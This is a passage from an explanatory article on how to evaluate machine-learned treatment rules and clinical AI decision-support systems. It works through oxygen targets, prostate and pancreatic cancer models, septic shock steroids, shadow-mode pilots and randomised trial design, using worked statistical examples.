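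Some models give each patient a priority score instead of a yes or no. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) defines TOC(u) as the average treatment effect among the share u of patients with the highest scores, minus the average effect in everyone. If severe patients are ranked first at the hospital, TOC(0.5) is 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 points, and TOC(1) is zero because the top 100% is everyone. A rank-weighted average treatment effect is a weighted average of TOC(u) across values of u. One choice of weights gives the Qini coefficient, a common measure of how well a model identifies the people who respond. Multiplying TOC(u) by u gives the PAPE of treating the top share u (0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25). If a score ranked patients at random, all of these measures would be zero, apart from chance.

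Medical papers more often report a test for a treatment-by-score interaction. The analyst fits a regression that predicts death from the treatment, the score and their product, and checks whether the product improves the fit. A significant result means that the treatment effect changes with the score, but not necessarily that it changes direction. For example, the hospital's drug interacts with severity, but every patient should still get it.

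The interaction also depends on the scale. Severe patients gain more from the drug in percentage points, but the drug multiplies the odds of survival by 1.5 in severe patients (from 1 to 1.5) and by 2.1 in mild patients (from 9 to 19). A logistic regression, which works with odds, would therefore find a larger effect in mild cases. The test also has little power. In an evenly randomised trial of 1,000 patients at the hospital, the 5-point difference between the two effects would have a standard error of about 5 points, and only about one such trial in six would detect it.

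The C-for-benefit measures how often matched pairs with a larger predicted benefit also had a larger observed benefit. Each pair consists of a treated and an untreated patient with similar predicted benefit. A pair's observed benefit is 1 if only the treated patient survived, −1 if only the untreated patient did, and 0 otherwise.

Each pair's result is mostly chance, so even an excellent model gets a low score. A model that predicted the drug's exact effect in both groups at the hospital would score about 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Yuan Xia, Paul Gustafson and Mohsen Sadatsafavi showed in 2023 that the correct model may not get the best score, and that the result depends on how the analyst forms the pairs.

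The table gives each measure for "treat only severe" in a trial at the invented hospital with even odds.

| Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over "treat all" | Treating everyone | −2.5 points |
| Gain over "treat none" | Treating no one | +5 points |
| PAPE | Treating a random half | +1.25 points |
| Matched minus unmatched survival | Doing the opposite | +2.5 points |
| Interaction | Effect in severe minus effect in mild cases | +5 points |
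| C-for-benefit | Guessing (0.5) | 0.53 |

Only the first row would tell a hospital that adopting the rule costs lives.

### Oxygen targets for patients on ventilators

Staff who set a ventilator must decide how much oxygen the patient's blood should carry. Too little or too much oxygen may do harm, and trials have found no average difference between lower and higher targets. *Lower or higher oxygenation targets in the intensive care unit* pooled two of these trials and found 90-day mortality of 40.4% with a lower target and 40.9% with a higher one. The researchers also compared the targets within 14 subgroups. Even if a target's effect were the same in everyone, 14 independent tests would have about an even chance of producing at least one significant result.

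In *Individualized Treatment Effects of Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adults* (2024), Buell, Spicer and colleagues instead combined many patient characteristics in a single model. They built it on 1,682 patients from PILOT, a trial at one US hospital that compared blood oxygen saturation targets of 90% and 98%. They tested it on all 965 patients from ICU-ROX, an earlier trial in 21 intensive-care units in Australia and New Zealand.

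The researchers tried six algorithms on the PILOT data and kept the one with the best adjusted Qini value. The chosen algorithm uses decision trees and works on the same principle as double machine learning. Its inputs were patient characteristics recorded before the trial treatment started, such as age, diagnosis, heart rate and blood pressure. For individual ICU-ROX patients, the model's predictions ranged from a 27.2 percentage point reduction in 28-day mortality with the lower oxygen target to a 34.4 percentage point increase.

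Buell and colleagues ranked the ICU-ROX patients by predicted effect, divided them into thirds and compared the trial's two arms within each third.

| Model's prediction | Deaths, lower target | Deaths, higher target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower target better | 54 of 165 (32.7%) | 61 of 157 (38.9%) | −6.1 points |
| Little difference | 47 of 164 (28.7%) | 45 of 158 (28.5%) | +0.2 points |
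| Higher target better | 51 of 155 (32.9%) | 33 of 166 (19.9%) | +13.0 points |

The interaction was significant (p = 0.02), and the C-for-benefit was 0.55 (confidence interval 0.50 to 0.60). This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because the researchers tested the model on a separate trial from another continent and the effects were in the predicted order.

#### How many deaths the model would prevent

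Buell and colleagues report that mortality would have been 6.4 percentage points lower (confidence interval 1.9 to 10.9) if every patient had received the oxygen target the model favoured rather than the one assigned at random. In an editorial quoted in UChicago Medicine's *Personalized oxygenation could improve outcomes for patients on ventilators*, the critical care specialist Derek Angus wrote that if the results were true and generalisable, "the consequences are staggering". A review of oxygen therapy, *Heterogeneity of treatment effect*, repeats the 6.4-point figure.

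The published deaths support a smaller gain. The table below shows the estimated result of applying each way of choosing a target to all 965 patients, using the death rates in the three thirds. The middle third gets the higher target under the model's advice and the lower one under the opposite advice. Changing the middle third's targets moves the result by less than a tenth of a point.

| Way of choosing the target | 28-day mortality |
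|---|---|
| Model's advice | 27.0% |
| Higher target for everyone | 29.1% |
| At random, as in the trial | 30.2% |
| Lower target for everyone | 31.4% |
| Opposite of the model's advice | 33.5% |

Following the model's advice is 6.4 points better than doing the opposite, before rounding. This is also the average of the three differences between the arms (6.1, 0.2 and 13.0), so the headline figure appears to compare following the advice with doing the opposite. The gain over random assignment is about 3 points.

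Following the model gains 2 points over giving everyone the higher target, which needs no model. This follows from the formula above, because the model moves a third of patients to the lower target and they gain 6.1 points on average. The confidence interval for that 6.1 is −4.3 to 16.5, so the difference from the higher target could be anywhere from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 5.5. Most of the significant interaction came from patients for whom the model and the simple rule agree.

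A two-point reduction in deaths would still be large for a change that costs almost nothing. But ICU-ROX cannot show that the reduction is real, and the trials differed in ways that could matter. The lower target in ICU-ROX allowed saturations of 91% to 96%, which overlaps with the 92% to 96% target of an intermediate PILOT group that the researchers left out. The model performed worse when they built it on ICU-ROX and tested it on PILOT, which they attribute to the smaller number of patients.

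#### Later oxygen trials

*Conservative oxygen therapy in mechanically ventilated critically ill adult patients* (Martin, Gould and Shahid, 2025) reports UK-ROX, a trial of 16,500 patients in 97 intensive-care units. According to Critical Care Reviews' *UK-ROX*, 2,908 of 8,211 patients (35.4%) on restricted oxygen died within 90 days, compared with 2,858 of 8,183 (34.9%) on usual care.

An average effect near zero is compatible with large benefits and harms that cancel out, as Buell and colleagues' model predicts. But their three differences do not quite cancel, and if they held among British patients, restricted oxygen would raise mortality by about 2.4 percentage points on average. The difference in UK-ROX was 0.5 points, with an interval of roughly −1 to 2, so at least one of the effects seen in ICU-ROX is probably too large or does not apply to British patients.

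UK-ROX would also allow a much more precise test of the model, provided the trial recorded the patient characteristics the model uses. If the model again favoured the lower target for a third of patients, the analysis could compare about 2,700 patients in each arm instead of 160, and the standard error would fall from 5.3 percentage points to about 1.3.

Buell and colleagues found that patients who seemed to benefit from a lower oxygen target were more likely to have a brain injury from lack of oxygen. The proportion was 26% in the third of patients that the model assigned to the lower target, compared with 11% in the third assigned to the higher one. *Conservative Oxygen Therapy Fails to Improve Functional Survival After Cardiac Arrest* (Baranwal, 2026) reports a later trial in this kind of patient, adults who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. Restricting oxygen did not improve their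 chance of surviving with good function. This weakens the idea that a lower target helps patients with this diagnosis, though the model uses much more than the diagnosis.

MRINZ, the New Zealand research institute that leads the still larger Mega-ROX trial, reports that it has enrolled 40,000 patients. According to the trial's entry in the ANZCTR registry, one target may be best for some diagnoses and the other for the rest. The trial therefore contains smaller trials, including ones for sepsis, brain injury and cardiac arrest, each with a hypothesis fixed in advance.

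### Hormone therapy and abiraterone for prostate cancer

The US company Artera develops models that analyse digital images of prostate biopsies together with clinical data. In 2023 Daniel Spratt and colleagues published a test of an Artera model that predicts who benefits from adding hormone therapy to radiotherapy. They trained the model on randomised trials, then applied it unchanged to 1,594 men from another trial, RTOG 9408, which had randomly assigned them to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy.

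The model predicted a benefit for 543 men (34%). Among them, hormone therapy cut the 15-year risk of distant metastasis (cancer that has spread to other parts of the body) by 10.5 percentage points. Among the other men it cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, and the difference in effect between the two groups was statistically significant (interaction p = 0.01).

These two differences allow the rule to be compared with treating everyone and treating no one. Treating only the 34% would prevent 0.34 × 10.5 = 3.6 metastases per 100 men. Treating everyone would prevent another 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.3. So the rule prevents slightly fewer metastases than treating everyone, but it keeps more than 90% of the benefit and spares two thirds of men the side effects of hormone therapy, such as hot flushes, fatigue and loss of sexual function. This is a reasonable trade, but it does not show that the model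 lengthens lives.

The rule's value depends on whether the men it spares would have benefited from hormone therapy. They might have benefited noticeably, since their hazard ratio for metastasis was 0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 1.43. A rule that withholds treatment from two thirds of men should also be tested on survival. In the original trial, 62% of men on hormone therapy were alive after ten years, compared with 57% of the others. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised Artera's prostate software to estimate patients' long-term outlook, which is a prediction of risk, not of treatment benefit.

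Also in 2025, the Institute of Cancer Research in London reported on a related Artera test for abiraterone, a stronger hormone drug. The researchers used biopsy images from more than 1,000 men in the STAMPEDE trial with high-risk cancer that had not spread. Among the quarter of men the test marked as likely to benefit, abiraterone cut the risk of death within five years from 17% to 9%. Among the others, the risk was 7% without the drug and 4% with it, a difference the researchers considered neither statistically nor clinically significant. They concluded that these men could do without the drug.

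| Rule | Deaths prevented per 100 men |
|---|---|
| Treat only the quarter with a positive test | 0.25 × 8 = 2.0 |
| Treat all | 2.0 + 0.75 × 3 = 4.25 |

Taken at face value, the estimates imply that following the rule would lose more than half of the lives that abiraterone saves. The 3-point difference may be partly due to chance, but a non-significant result does not show that the drug has no effect. The relative benefit seems similar in the two groups, since abiraterone prevented about half of the deaths in one and slightly less than half in the other. We would expect this pattern if the test identified men at high risk and the drug worked equally well for everyone.

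Abiraterone's cost and its effects on the heart and liver are among the good reasons to reserve it for men at high risk. A doctor could identify these men with any accurate measure of risk, so the relevant comparison is between the Artera test and the existing risk scores.

### Chemotherapy for pancreatic cancer

The two standard chemotherapy regimens for pancreatic cancer that has spread are modified FOLFIRINOX (fluorouracil, folinic acid, irinotecan and oxaliplatin) and gemcitabine with nab-paclitaxel. They perform similarly on average, so a test that matched patients to regimens would be useful. The trial reported in *PASS-01* (2025) randomly assigned previously untreated patients to one or the other. Its main analysis compared progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, at a significance level of 0.3 instead of the usual 0.05. A small trial can reach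 that level more easily, but false positives are also more likely.

*External validation of a multimodal machine learning system to predict outcomes* (Quan, Henault and colleagues, 2025) applied a model called MULTIPL to this trial. The researchers had trained it on COMPASS, an earlier study, using clinical data and the tumour's DNA and RNA. It predicted whether chemotherapy would control the disease with an AUC of 0.733, where AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient whose disease was controlled than to one whose disease was not. The quarter of patients with the best predictions lived for a median of 13.9 months, compared with 8.6 for the rest. The researchers saw potential for the model to guide personalised treatment, but the same difference in survival would appear if the top quarter had a good outlook on either regimen.

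In an August 2026 preprint, summarised in Yesil Science's *AI fails to predict pancreatic cancer drug choice* (2026), the same group tested directly whether its model could guide the choice of drug. They trained this version on 268 COMPASS patients, adding images of tumour tissue, and tested it alongside other biomarkers on the 160 patients of PASS-01. It had the highest C-index for survival, 0.595, and the patients it classified as high-risk died at 1.62 times the rate of the others. On the primary endpoint, none of the biomarkers, including the model, significantly predicted which regimen would give a patient longer progression-free survival.

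A secondary result looked better for MULTIPL. Patients for whom it recommended gemcitabine with nab-paclitaxel died at 0.47 times the rate on that regimen as on FOLFIRINOX (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.82). Patients for whom it recommended FOLFIRINOX lived equally long on either. But the model's gain over giving everyone gemcitabine with nab-paclitaxel is the share of patients it moves to FOLFIRINOX multiplied by what they gain from the move, and they gained nothing. On these figures, patients would have lived as long if doctors had always chosen gemcitabine with nab-paclitaxel as if they had followed the model, and some would have been spared the more intensive regimen.

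#### A second model on the same trial

Results for another model on PASS-01 came out in October 2026. Cambridge Enterprise's *Independent test shows Concr’s 'digital twins' predict whether chemotherapy will control* (2026) describes FarrSight, a platform from the company Concr, in which Cambridge Enterprise's venture arm invests. Concr made its predictions without seeing any outcomes, and researchers in Toronto scored the predictions. Of the 160 patients, 115 were assessable. The disease came under control in 76% of those for whom FarrSight predicted control and in 48% of the others.

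That result is again about outlook. The evidence on choosing between drugs is that patients who happened to receive the regimen FarrSight favoured had a 26% lower risk of death than those who received the other regimen. This compares following the model with doing the opposite. The announcement gives no confidence interval, but even if all 160 patients had died and half of them had received the favoured regimen, the interval for the hazard ratio of 0.74 would run from about 0.54 to 1.01. Cambridge Enterprise reasonably calls the finding an early sign.

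Blinding removes the suspicion that Concr fitted its model to the trial outcomes, but it does not prevent false positives, which will become more likely as more teams test models on the trial. FarrSight was the first outside model in the PASS-01 Challenge. If ten worthless models with unrelated recommendations entered, the chance that at least one showed a significant benefit for matched patients would be about one in five.

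#### Chemotherapy after surgery

Patients who have had a pancreatic tumour removed face a similar choice, and the PRODIGE-24 trial has provided the test data. The ASCO Post's *AI Biomarker May Guide Adjuvant Chemotherapy in Resected Pancreatic Cancer* reports on PANCprAId, a model that predicts from images of tumour tissue whether a patient will do relatively better on gemcitabine or modified FOLFIRINOX. Beaufils and colleagues built it using data from 231 patients at several hospitals and tested it on 313 patients from the trial, where it identified groups that differed in how much they benefited from the two regimens.

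Modified FOLFIRINOX is the standard treatment for these patients, so PANCprAId could lengthen lives only if the patients it assigns to gemcitabine live longer on it than they would on FOLFIRINOX. Other attempts to find such patients in the same trial have mostly failed. The ASCO Post's *Genomic Profiles and Adjuvant Chemotherapy Outcomes in Resected Pancreatic Cancer* describes an analysis by Witz and colleagues in which most genetic features of the tumour helped predict a patient's outlook but not which regimen would work better.

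### Corticosteroids for septic shock

Corticosteroids such as hydrocortisone raise blood pressure in septic shock and dampen inflammation, but they can also weaken the response to infection. *Corticosteroids in septic shock* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main trials. In CORTICUS and ADRENAL, patients on hydrocortisone came out of shock sooner but were no more likely to survive. In APROCCHSS, which enrolled patients with more severe shock and added a second steroid, fludrocortisone, treatment reduced mortality. These results suggest that some patients may benefit more than others, although the trials also tested different drugs.

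In 2020 Romain Pirracchio and colleagues trained a model on 2,548 patients from corticosteroid trials to estimate the drugs' effect on each patient. The median estimated benefit was a 2.9-percentage-point reduction in 90-day mortality. The main result was an AUC of 0.77 for predicting death, which does not measure treatment benefit. Their external test had only 75 patients, too few to test a treatment effect, because the difference in mortality between two halves of such a group has a standard error of more than 11 points.

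Jia and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2026 and concluded that no prospective study has shown an AI model, reinforcement learning policy or other rule to be useful for choosing who should get corticosteroids. Researchers have reported that the drugs' effect varies with patterns of gene activity in the blood, but Jia and colleagues describe these findings as exploratory, and some needed correction after publication.

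It also warns against using a patient's early response, such as a recovery in blood pressure, as if it had been available at the start. Randomisation does not prevent this error, because a trial dataset also includes measurements taken after the first dose.

### Limits of completed trials

A trial covers only the treatments and patients its designers chose. PASS-01 excluded people with inherited mutations in BRCA1, BRCA2 or PALB2, so researchers cannot use its data to test a drug-matching model on such patients. RTOG 9408 recruited its patients in the 1990s and early 2000s, and radiotherapy has improved since. Most trials randomise each patient once, so they cannot test a policy that adjusts doses every few hours, as the AI Clinician does. Testing such a policy without a model of doctors' choices would require a trial that randomised patients again at each decision.

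Researchers sometimes learn a rule and test it on the same trial, which can show a large gain where none exists. Suppose a drug has no effect on anyone, and 70% of the 1,000 patients in a trial survive. A researcher sorts the patients into 20 groups of 50, with 25 in each arm, and recommends for each group whichever option had more survivors. In a typical group, survival will differ between the arms by about 10 points through chance alone. When tested on the same 1,000 patients, the rule will seem to raise survival by about 5 points compared with treating everyone.

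Testing the rule on a separate trial avoids the problem, as in the oxygen and prostate studies. Where there is only one trial, Imai and Li provide a method for using it for both learning and testing. The researcher divides the patients into, say, five parts, learns a rule on four of them, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test set. The average gain is a fair estimate for the learning algorithm, but not for any single rule that a hospital could adopt, because the algorithm produced five slightly different rules. Imai and Li's standard errors allow for the extra variation among these rules.

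Finally, nobody in these trials saw the model's advice. The staff in ICU-ROX aimed for the oxygen target each patient was randomly assigned, whereas a doctor using the model could reject a recommendation that seemed wrong. The estimated 2-point gain over the higher target comes entirely from the third of patients for whom the model advises less oxygen, and cautious doctors may be least willing to follow those recommendations.

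## Testing a rule on new patients

Researchers have to run the software on current hospital patients to find out what happens when doctors see a rule's advice. A cautious team starts in shadow mode, where the system runs on live patient data but the treating clinicians don't see its advice. The team then shows the advice to a few clinicians at the bedside, and finally counts deaths in a randomised trial.

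### Shadow mode and bedside pilots

Shadow mode reveals some faults that testing on past records misses. A finished record contains every measurement, including those taken after the treatment or received by the computer hours late, but a live system has only the measurements that have arrived so far. In the earlier vasopressor example, the algorithm went wrong because it used the blood pressure from the end of the window. In shadow mode, that reading would not exist yet when the doctor had to decide, and the developers would notice that it was missing.

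Shadow mode cannot show whether patients would live longer if the advice were followed, because nobody acts on it. An analyst could compare patients whose treatment happened to match the advice with those whose treatment did not, but this repeats the matched comparison and has the same confounding.

The team behind the AI Clinician, the sepsis dosing system, registered two studies of this kind in London. The first, XP1, is registered as Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*. The software was to run on data from intensive-care patients in two NHS trusts. Senior doctors who were not treating these patients would write down their own choice of doses, see the system's doses, and then choose again. They would also rate the system's doses on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The recruitment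 target was 15.

The researchers planned to measure the median gap between the system's doses and the doctors', the share of the system's doses in each rating category, and technical results such as how often essential data were missing. They also planned to record deaths, but every patient would receive usual care, so there would be no comparison group. An ethics committee approved the study in January 2022, according to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*.

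Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the second study, which was to put the system on bedside computers in four intensive-care units at the same two trusts. The target was 64 participants, apparently counting doctors as well as patients. Each time doctors used the system, they would say whether the recommended dose looked right, whether they would change their prescription because of it, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give it. The researchers would also count technical failures. Survival was not an outcome, and the study had no control group. It was meant to prepare for a large randomised trial.

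The team does not appear to have published results from either study. The XP2 entry describes XP1 as a step that allowed a safety check, but gives no figures. Imperial College London last updated the entry in February 2023, four months before XP2's planned end, and the registry has since changed the study's status to "unknown".

The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes how the researchers defined five scenarios in which a decision was likely to be unsafe and compared how often the system and human doctors broke rules set by experts. They then retrained the system with a penalty for each breach, which made it safer in those scenarios. They also watched 40 doctors respond to AI advice in a simulated intensive-care unit to learn what leads doctors to trust or question it.

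### Why agreement with doctors is not evidence of survival

Shadow studies and pilots mostly report how often doctors agree with the system. Suppose the invented hospital ran four rules in shadow mode and counted how often each one matched the doctors' decisions.

| Rule | Agreement with doctors | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Treat only severe | 80% | 75% |
| Treat all | 50% | 77.5% |
| Treat none | 50% | 70% |
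| Treat only mild | 20% | 72.5% |

The rule that agrees most often with doctors' decisions is not the best one, and the best and worst rules agree with them equally often. A rule that copied every doctor's decision would agree 100% of the time but save no additional patients, because its value would be the same as that of current practice, 74.5%.

Ratings from doctors have the same weakness. In *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, Micocci, Kettley-linsell and colleagues interviewed nine intensive-care doctors and nurses at three London hospitals about using AI in sepsis. The staff preferred advice that matched their own view, so a high rating may only mean that they already held the same view. If doctors in XP1 moved their doses towards the system's, that would show that the advice influenced them, but bad advice can influence them too.

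Doctors' opinions are still useful for safety. If several experienced doctors call a dose "certainly too high", the developers should find out why before anyone gives it to a patient.

Doctors may also follow only part of the advice. HospiMedica's *AI-based system to recommend clinical treatments for sepsis patients in ICU* describes a study in which 24 intensive-care clinicians used a version of the AI Clinician on four simulated cases. Most accepted some parts of a recommendation and rejected others. A doctor who uses the system's fluid dose but not its vasopressor dose gives a combination that neither the rule nor usual care would have chosen, so an estimate of the rule's value from past records does not cover that patient.

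### Moving a rule to the emergency department

Doctors often begin treating sepsis in the emergency department, but the AI Clinician learned from intensive-care records. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (2025), Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues used the AI Clinician as an example to examine whether emergency department data are adequate for such models. Their team included Matthieu Komorowski, who led the original AI Clinician paper. Judging by their title, they had difficulty moving the model to emergency care.

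The model may be hard to use on patients who have just arrived, because it needs many measurements to decide which state a patient is in. Someone who arrived 20 minutes ago may have a recorded heart rate and blood pressure but no blood results, so the software has to estimate the missing values. If a patient's lactate is dangerously high but the software assumes it is normal, it may place the patient in a milder state and recommend the dose for that state.

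Past treatment is another likely problem. Most patients have already had fluids by the time they reach intensive care, so the records show the effect of a further litre but contain little about the first. A system that did well in an intensive-care pilot would therefore need a new shadow study before an emergency department used it.

### Whom to randomise

In a randomised trial of a treatment rule, researchers usually randomise who gets the advice, and the doctor still chooses the treatment. The researchers then compare everyone assigned to advice with everyone assigned to usual care, whether or not the doctors followed the advice. Counting only the patients whose doctors followed it would bring back confounding, because doctors have reasons for rejecting advice.

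The simplest design randomises patients, but the same doctors then treat both groups. If doctors learned from the software to start vasopressin earlier, they would probably do so for the control patients too, and the difference between the groups would shrink. The software could also direct scarce intensive-care beds to patients in the advice group, leaving fewer for the controls, which would make the advice look better than it is.

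Randomising clinicians avoids much of this. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, chose this design for a trial in Kenya because clinicians could not realistically switch between working with and without the software. But patients sometimes see more than one clinician. The researchers left out 306 patients who had seen clinicians from both groups and another 254 who had seen several from the same group. In intensive care, where the doctors change with every shift, almost every patient would see several clinicians.

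Randomising whole hospitals keeps the groups apart, but each group then contains few hospitals, and patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. If each hospital contributes m patients and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many patients as one that randomises individual patients. With 281 patients per hospital and a correlation of only 0.01, it needs 3.8 times as many.

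Researchers can also randomise only the patients for whom the rule and usual care differ. The doctor first records a treatment plan, and the software compares it with the rule's recommendation, which the doctor cannot yet see. If the two agree, the patient gets the planned treatment and does not enter the trial. If they differ, researchers randomise whether the doctor sees the recommendation. Patients whose care the advice would not change add only chance variation, so the trial can be much smaller without them.

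A trial that randomises only patients for whom the rule and the doctor disagree has practical drawbacks. Doctors have to commit to a plan before they see any advice, which takes time in an emergency and may make them more careful. When a patient needs repeated decisions, the rule and the doctor may agree at first and disagree later, so the researchers might randomise each patient at the first disagreement. The trial also can't measure any benefit of advice that confirms a doctor's plan, such as faster treatment.

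### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose mortality is p₁ under usual care and p₂ with advice. To have an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about this many patients in each arm:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The difference in mortality is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients.

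Suppose 20% of patients die under usual care, and the advice changes treatment for one patient in five and cuts their mortality from 20% to 15%. Mortality across all patients then falls by one fifth of 5 points, from 20% to 19%. The table gives the size of a trial that randomises everyone and of one that randomises only the patients whose care the advice would change.

| Who enters the trial | Advice followed | Mortality, usual care and advice | Patients per arm | Patients screened |
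|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Always | 20% and 19% | 24,600 | 49,300 |
| Only patients whose care would change | Always | 20% and 15% | 900 | 9,000 |
| Everyone | Half the time | 20% and 19.5% | 99,500 | 199,000 |
| Only patients whose care would change | Half the time | 20% and 17.5% | 3,800 | 38,000 |

Restricting the trial to patients whose care would change cuts the number of randomised patients by a factor of 27. It cuts the number of screened patients by a factor of only about 5, because the researchers must screen five patients to find each eligible one.

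The fourfold increase when doctors follow half of the recommendations assumes that they accept or reject them at random. The increase is smaller if they mostly reject recommendations that would have done harm, and larger if they mostly reject ones that would have helped, which may happen when a recommendation is unusual.

The AI Clinician's developers estimate that it could cut sepsis mortality by a relative 10%. Their registry entries list 48,000 deaths a year among 250,000 UK sepsis patients, a mortality rate of 19.2%, so a trial would have to detect a fall to 17.3%. This would take about 6,300 patients per arm if doctors followed its advice.

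Rules that change the care of many patients are the easiest to test in a trial, but past records contain the least evidence about them. For example, the vasopressin rule from OVISS would change the care of more than half of patients.

#### The choice of control group

A rule that beats usual care may still be worse than a simpler rule. At the invented hospital, this is true of "treat only severe", which reduces mortality from 25.5% under usual care to 25%. A trial of all patients would need about 118,500 per arm to detect this reduction. A trial limited to the 200 in every 1,000 patients whose usual treatment differs from the one the rule recommends would compare mortality of 27.5% with 25% and need about 4,900 per arm.

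If either trial succeeded, the hospital might adopt the rule without learning that treating everyone would bring mortality down to 22.5%. A direct comparison of "treat only severe" with "treat all" would need only about 4,500 patients per arm, because their mortality rates differ by 2.5 percentage points. It would be smaller and more useful than the trial of all patients. Few hospitals would agree to it if current guidelines reserved the drug for severe cases, but it would be reasonable for many treatments whose use varies between doctors.

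### An alert that warned of high risk

Randomised trials of medical AI are uncommon, and trials that measure deaths are rarer. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2026) counts 86 published randomised evaluations of machine learning in real clinical settings up to 2024. Topol wrote in *When medical AI is lifesaving* (2024) that none of the 88 earlier trials he had reviewed had reducing deaths as its main goal.

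*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, published in 2024, describes a trial in Taiwan that randomised 15,965 patients under 39 physicians. An AI model read each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and estimated the risk of death. In the intervention group, physicians received a report and a warning if the risk was high.

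Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group and 4.3% of controls died. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), so the data are compatible with anything from a large benefit to almost none. If the estimate is right, the alert prevented about one death for every 140 patients. The benefit was mainly among patients whose electrocardiograms the model classed as high-risk, with a hazard ratio of 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.90). High-risk patients in the intervention group also received more intensive care than high-risk controls.

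According to The Educated Patient's *ECG alerts powered by AI could reduce deadly cardiac events*, physicians received a message that the patient had a high risk of dying, with a request to "intensively attend to the patient's conditions". The message did not recommend a treatment, so physicians had to decide what to do. The researchers acknowledge that they do not fully know how the alert reduced deaths. The trial therefore supports using this warning in similar hospitals, but does not test whether a learned rule can choose treatments.

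One secondary effect looks implausibly large. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% of the intervention group died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% of the controls (hazard ratio 0.07, confidence interval 0.01 to 0.56). An alert that only calls for attention is unlikely to prevent more than 90% of cardiac deaths, and the wide interval suggests that the result is based on very few deaths.

In a later Taiwanese trial, electrocardiogram alerts did not reduce deaths. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* that the trial randomised 13,631 inpatients and tested an alert that flagged a probable weak heartbeat. Doctors diagnosed the condition more often with the alert, but 30-day mortality was 4.3% with it and 4.5% without (hazard ratio 1.00, interval 0.84 to 1.17). The two alerts flagged different things, so this result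 does not contradict the earlier trial, but finding more disease does not necessarily save lives within a month.

### Decision support after a stroke

GOLDEN BRIDGE II tested software that recommends treatments for ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks blood flow to the brain. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomised 77 Chinese hospitals that enrolled 21,603 patients. Doctors at 38 hospitals received an AI analysis of brain scans, a classification of the stroke's cause and evidence-based treatment recommendations. The other 39 hospitals provided usual care.

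Within three months, 2.9% of patients at the hospitals with the software had another stroke or a heart attack, or died of vascular disease, compared with 3.9% at the others. The adjusted hazard ratio was 0.74 (interval 0.58 to 0.93), and the difference persisted at 12 months (4.0% against 5.5%). Deaths from all causes and disability did not differ significantly at three, six or 12 months.

The software's effect on care was small for so large a reduction in events. Doctors delivered 91.4% of the recommended items of care with the software and 89.8% without it. Patients were due between seven and eight items each on average, so 100 patients treated with the software received about 12 more items and had one fewer vascular event. The software may have improved care in ways that these items do not capture, such as a better match between the drug and the cause of the stroke, or the two groups of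 hospitals may have differed in other ways. BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care* reports the researchers' caution that care patterns and outpatient treatment may have varied between hospitals. A Beijing technology company helped fund the trial.

The learned part of this system analysed scans and helped to classify the stroke. The treatment recommendations came from published evidence, as in a guideline. The trial is good evidence that software can help doctors apply what is already known, but it did not test a treatment rule learned from past patients' data.

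### Language-model support in Kenyan clinics

The Kenyan trial took place at 16 primary care clinics run by Penda Health, a company in Nairobi. Many of the staff who see patients there are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The software, AI Consult, sends their notes to a large language model. An earlier study of the system, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), describes it as a safety net that checks decisions such as diagnosis and treatment at key points in the visit.

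Between April and July 2025, Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients under 103 clinical officers, 52 with the software and 51 without. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which experts judged. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the software and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the software but is not statistically significant.

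The raw figures and the adjusted result point in opposite directions. By chance, the clinical officers with and without the software were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the software and 24 saw one without, and at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failure was more common at clinics where most patients saw an officer with the software, the raw comparison would make the software look worse than it was, much as severity made the drug look worse at the invented hospital. Adjustment is therefore sensible, but the software appears beneficial only after it.

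The trial was also too small to reliably detect the size of effect that seems likely. About 4,650 patients per arm give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to about 1.3%, a reduction of more than a third. Allowing for similar outcomes among patients of the same clinician would lower that chance. The researchers estimate that the software may have prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, and conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

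Six people died during the study, too few to compare deaths between the groups. Deaths and hospital admissions together numbered 17 in the control group and 14 in the intervention group. The researchers found no sign that the software had caused harm.

#### What the clinicians did with the advice

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the software had raised a red alert, its most serious warning. The panel rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinical officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. If partial adherence counts as half, they followed about 48% of it, close to the 50% in the sample-size table. The panel judged the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified in 72% of cases.

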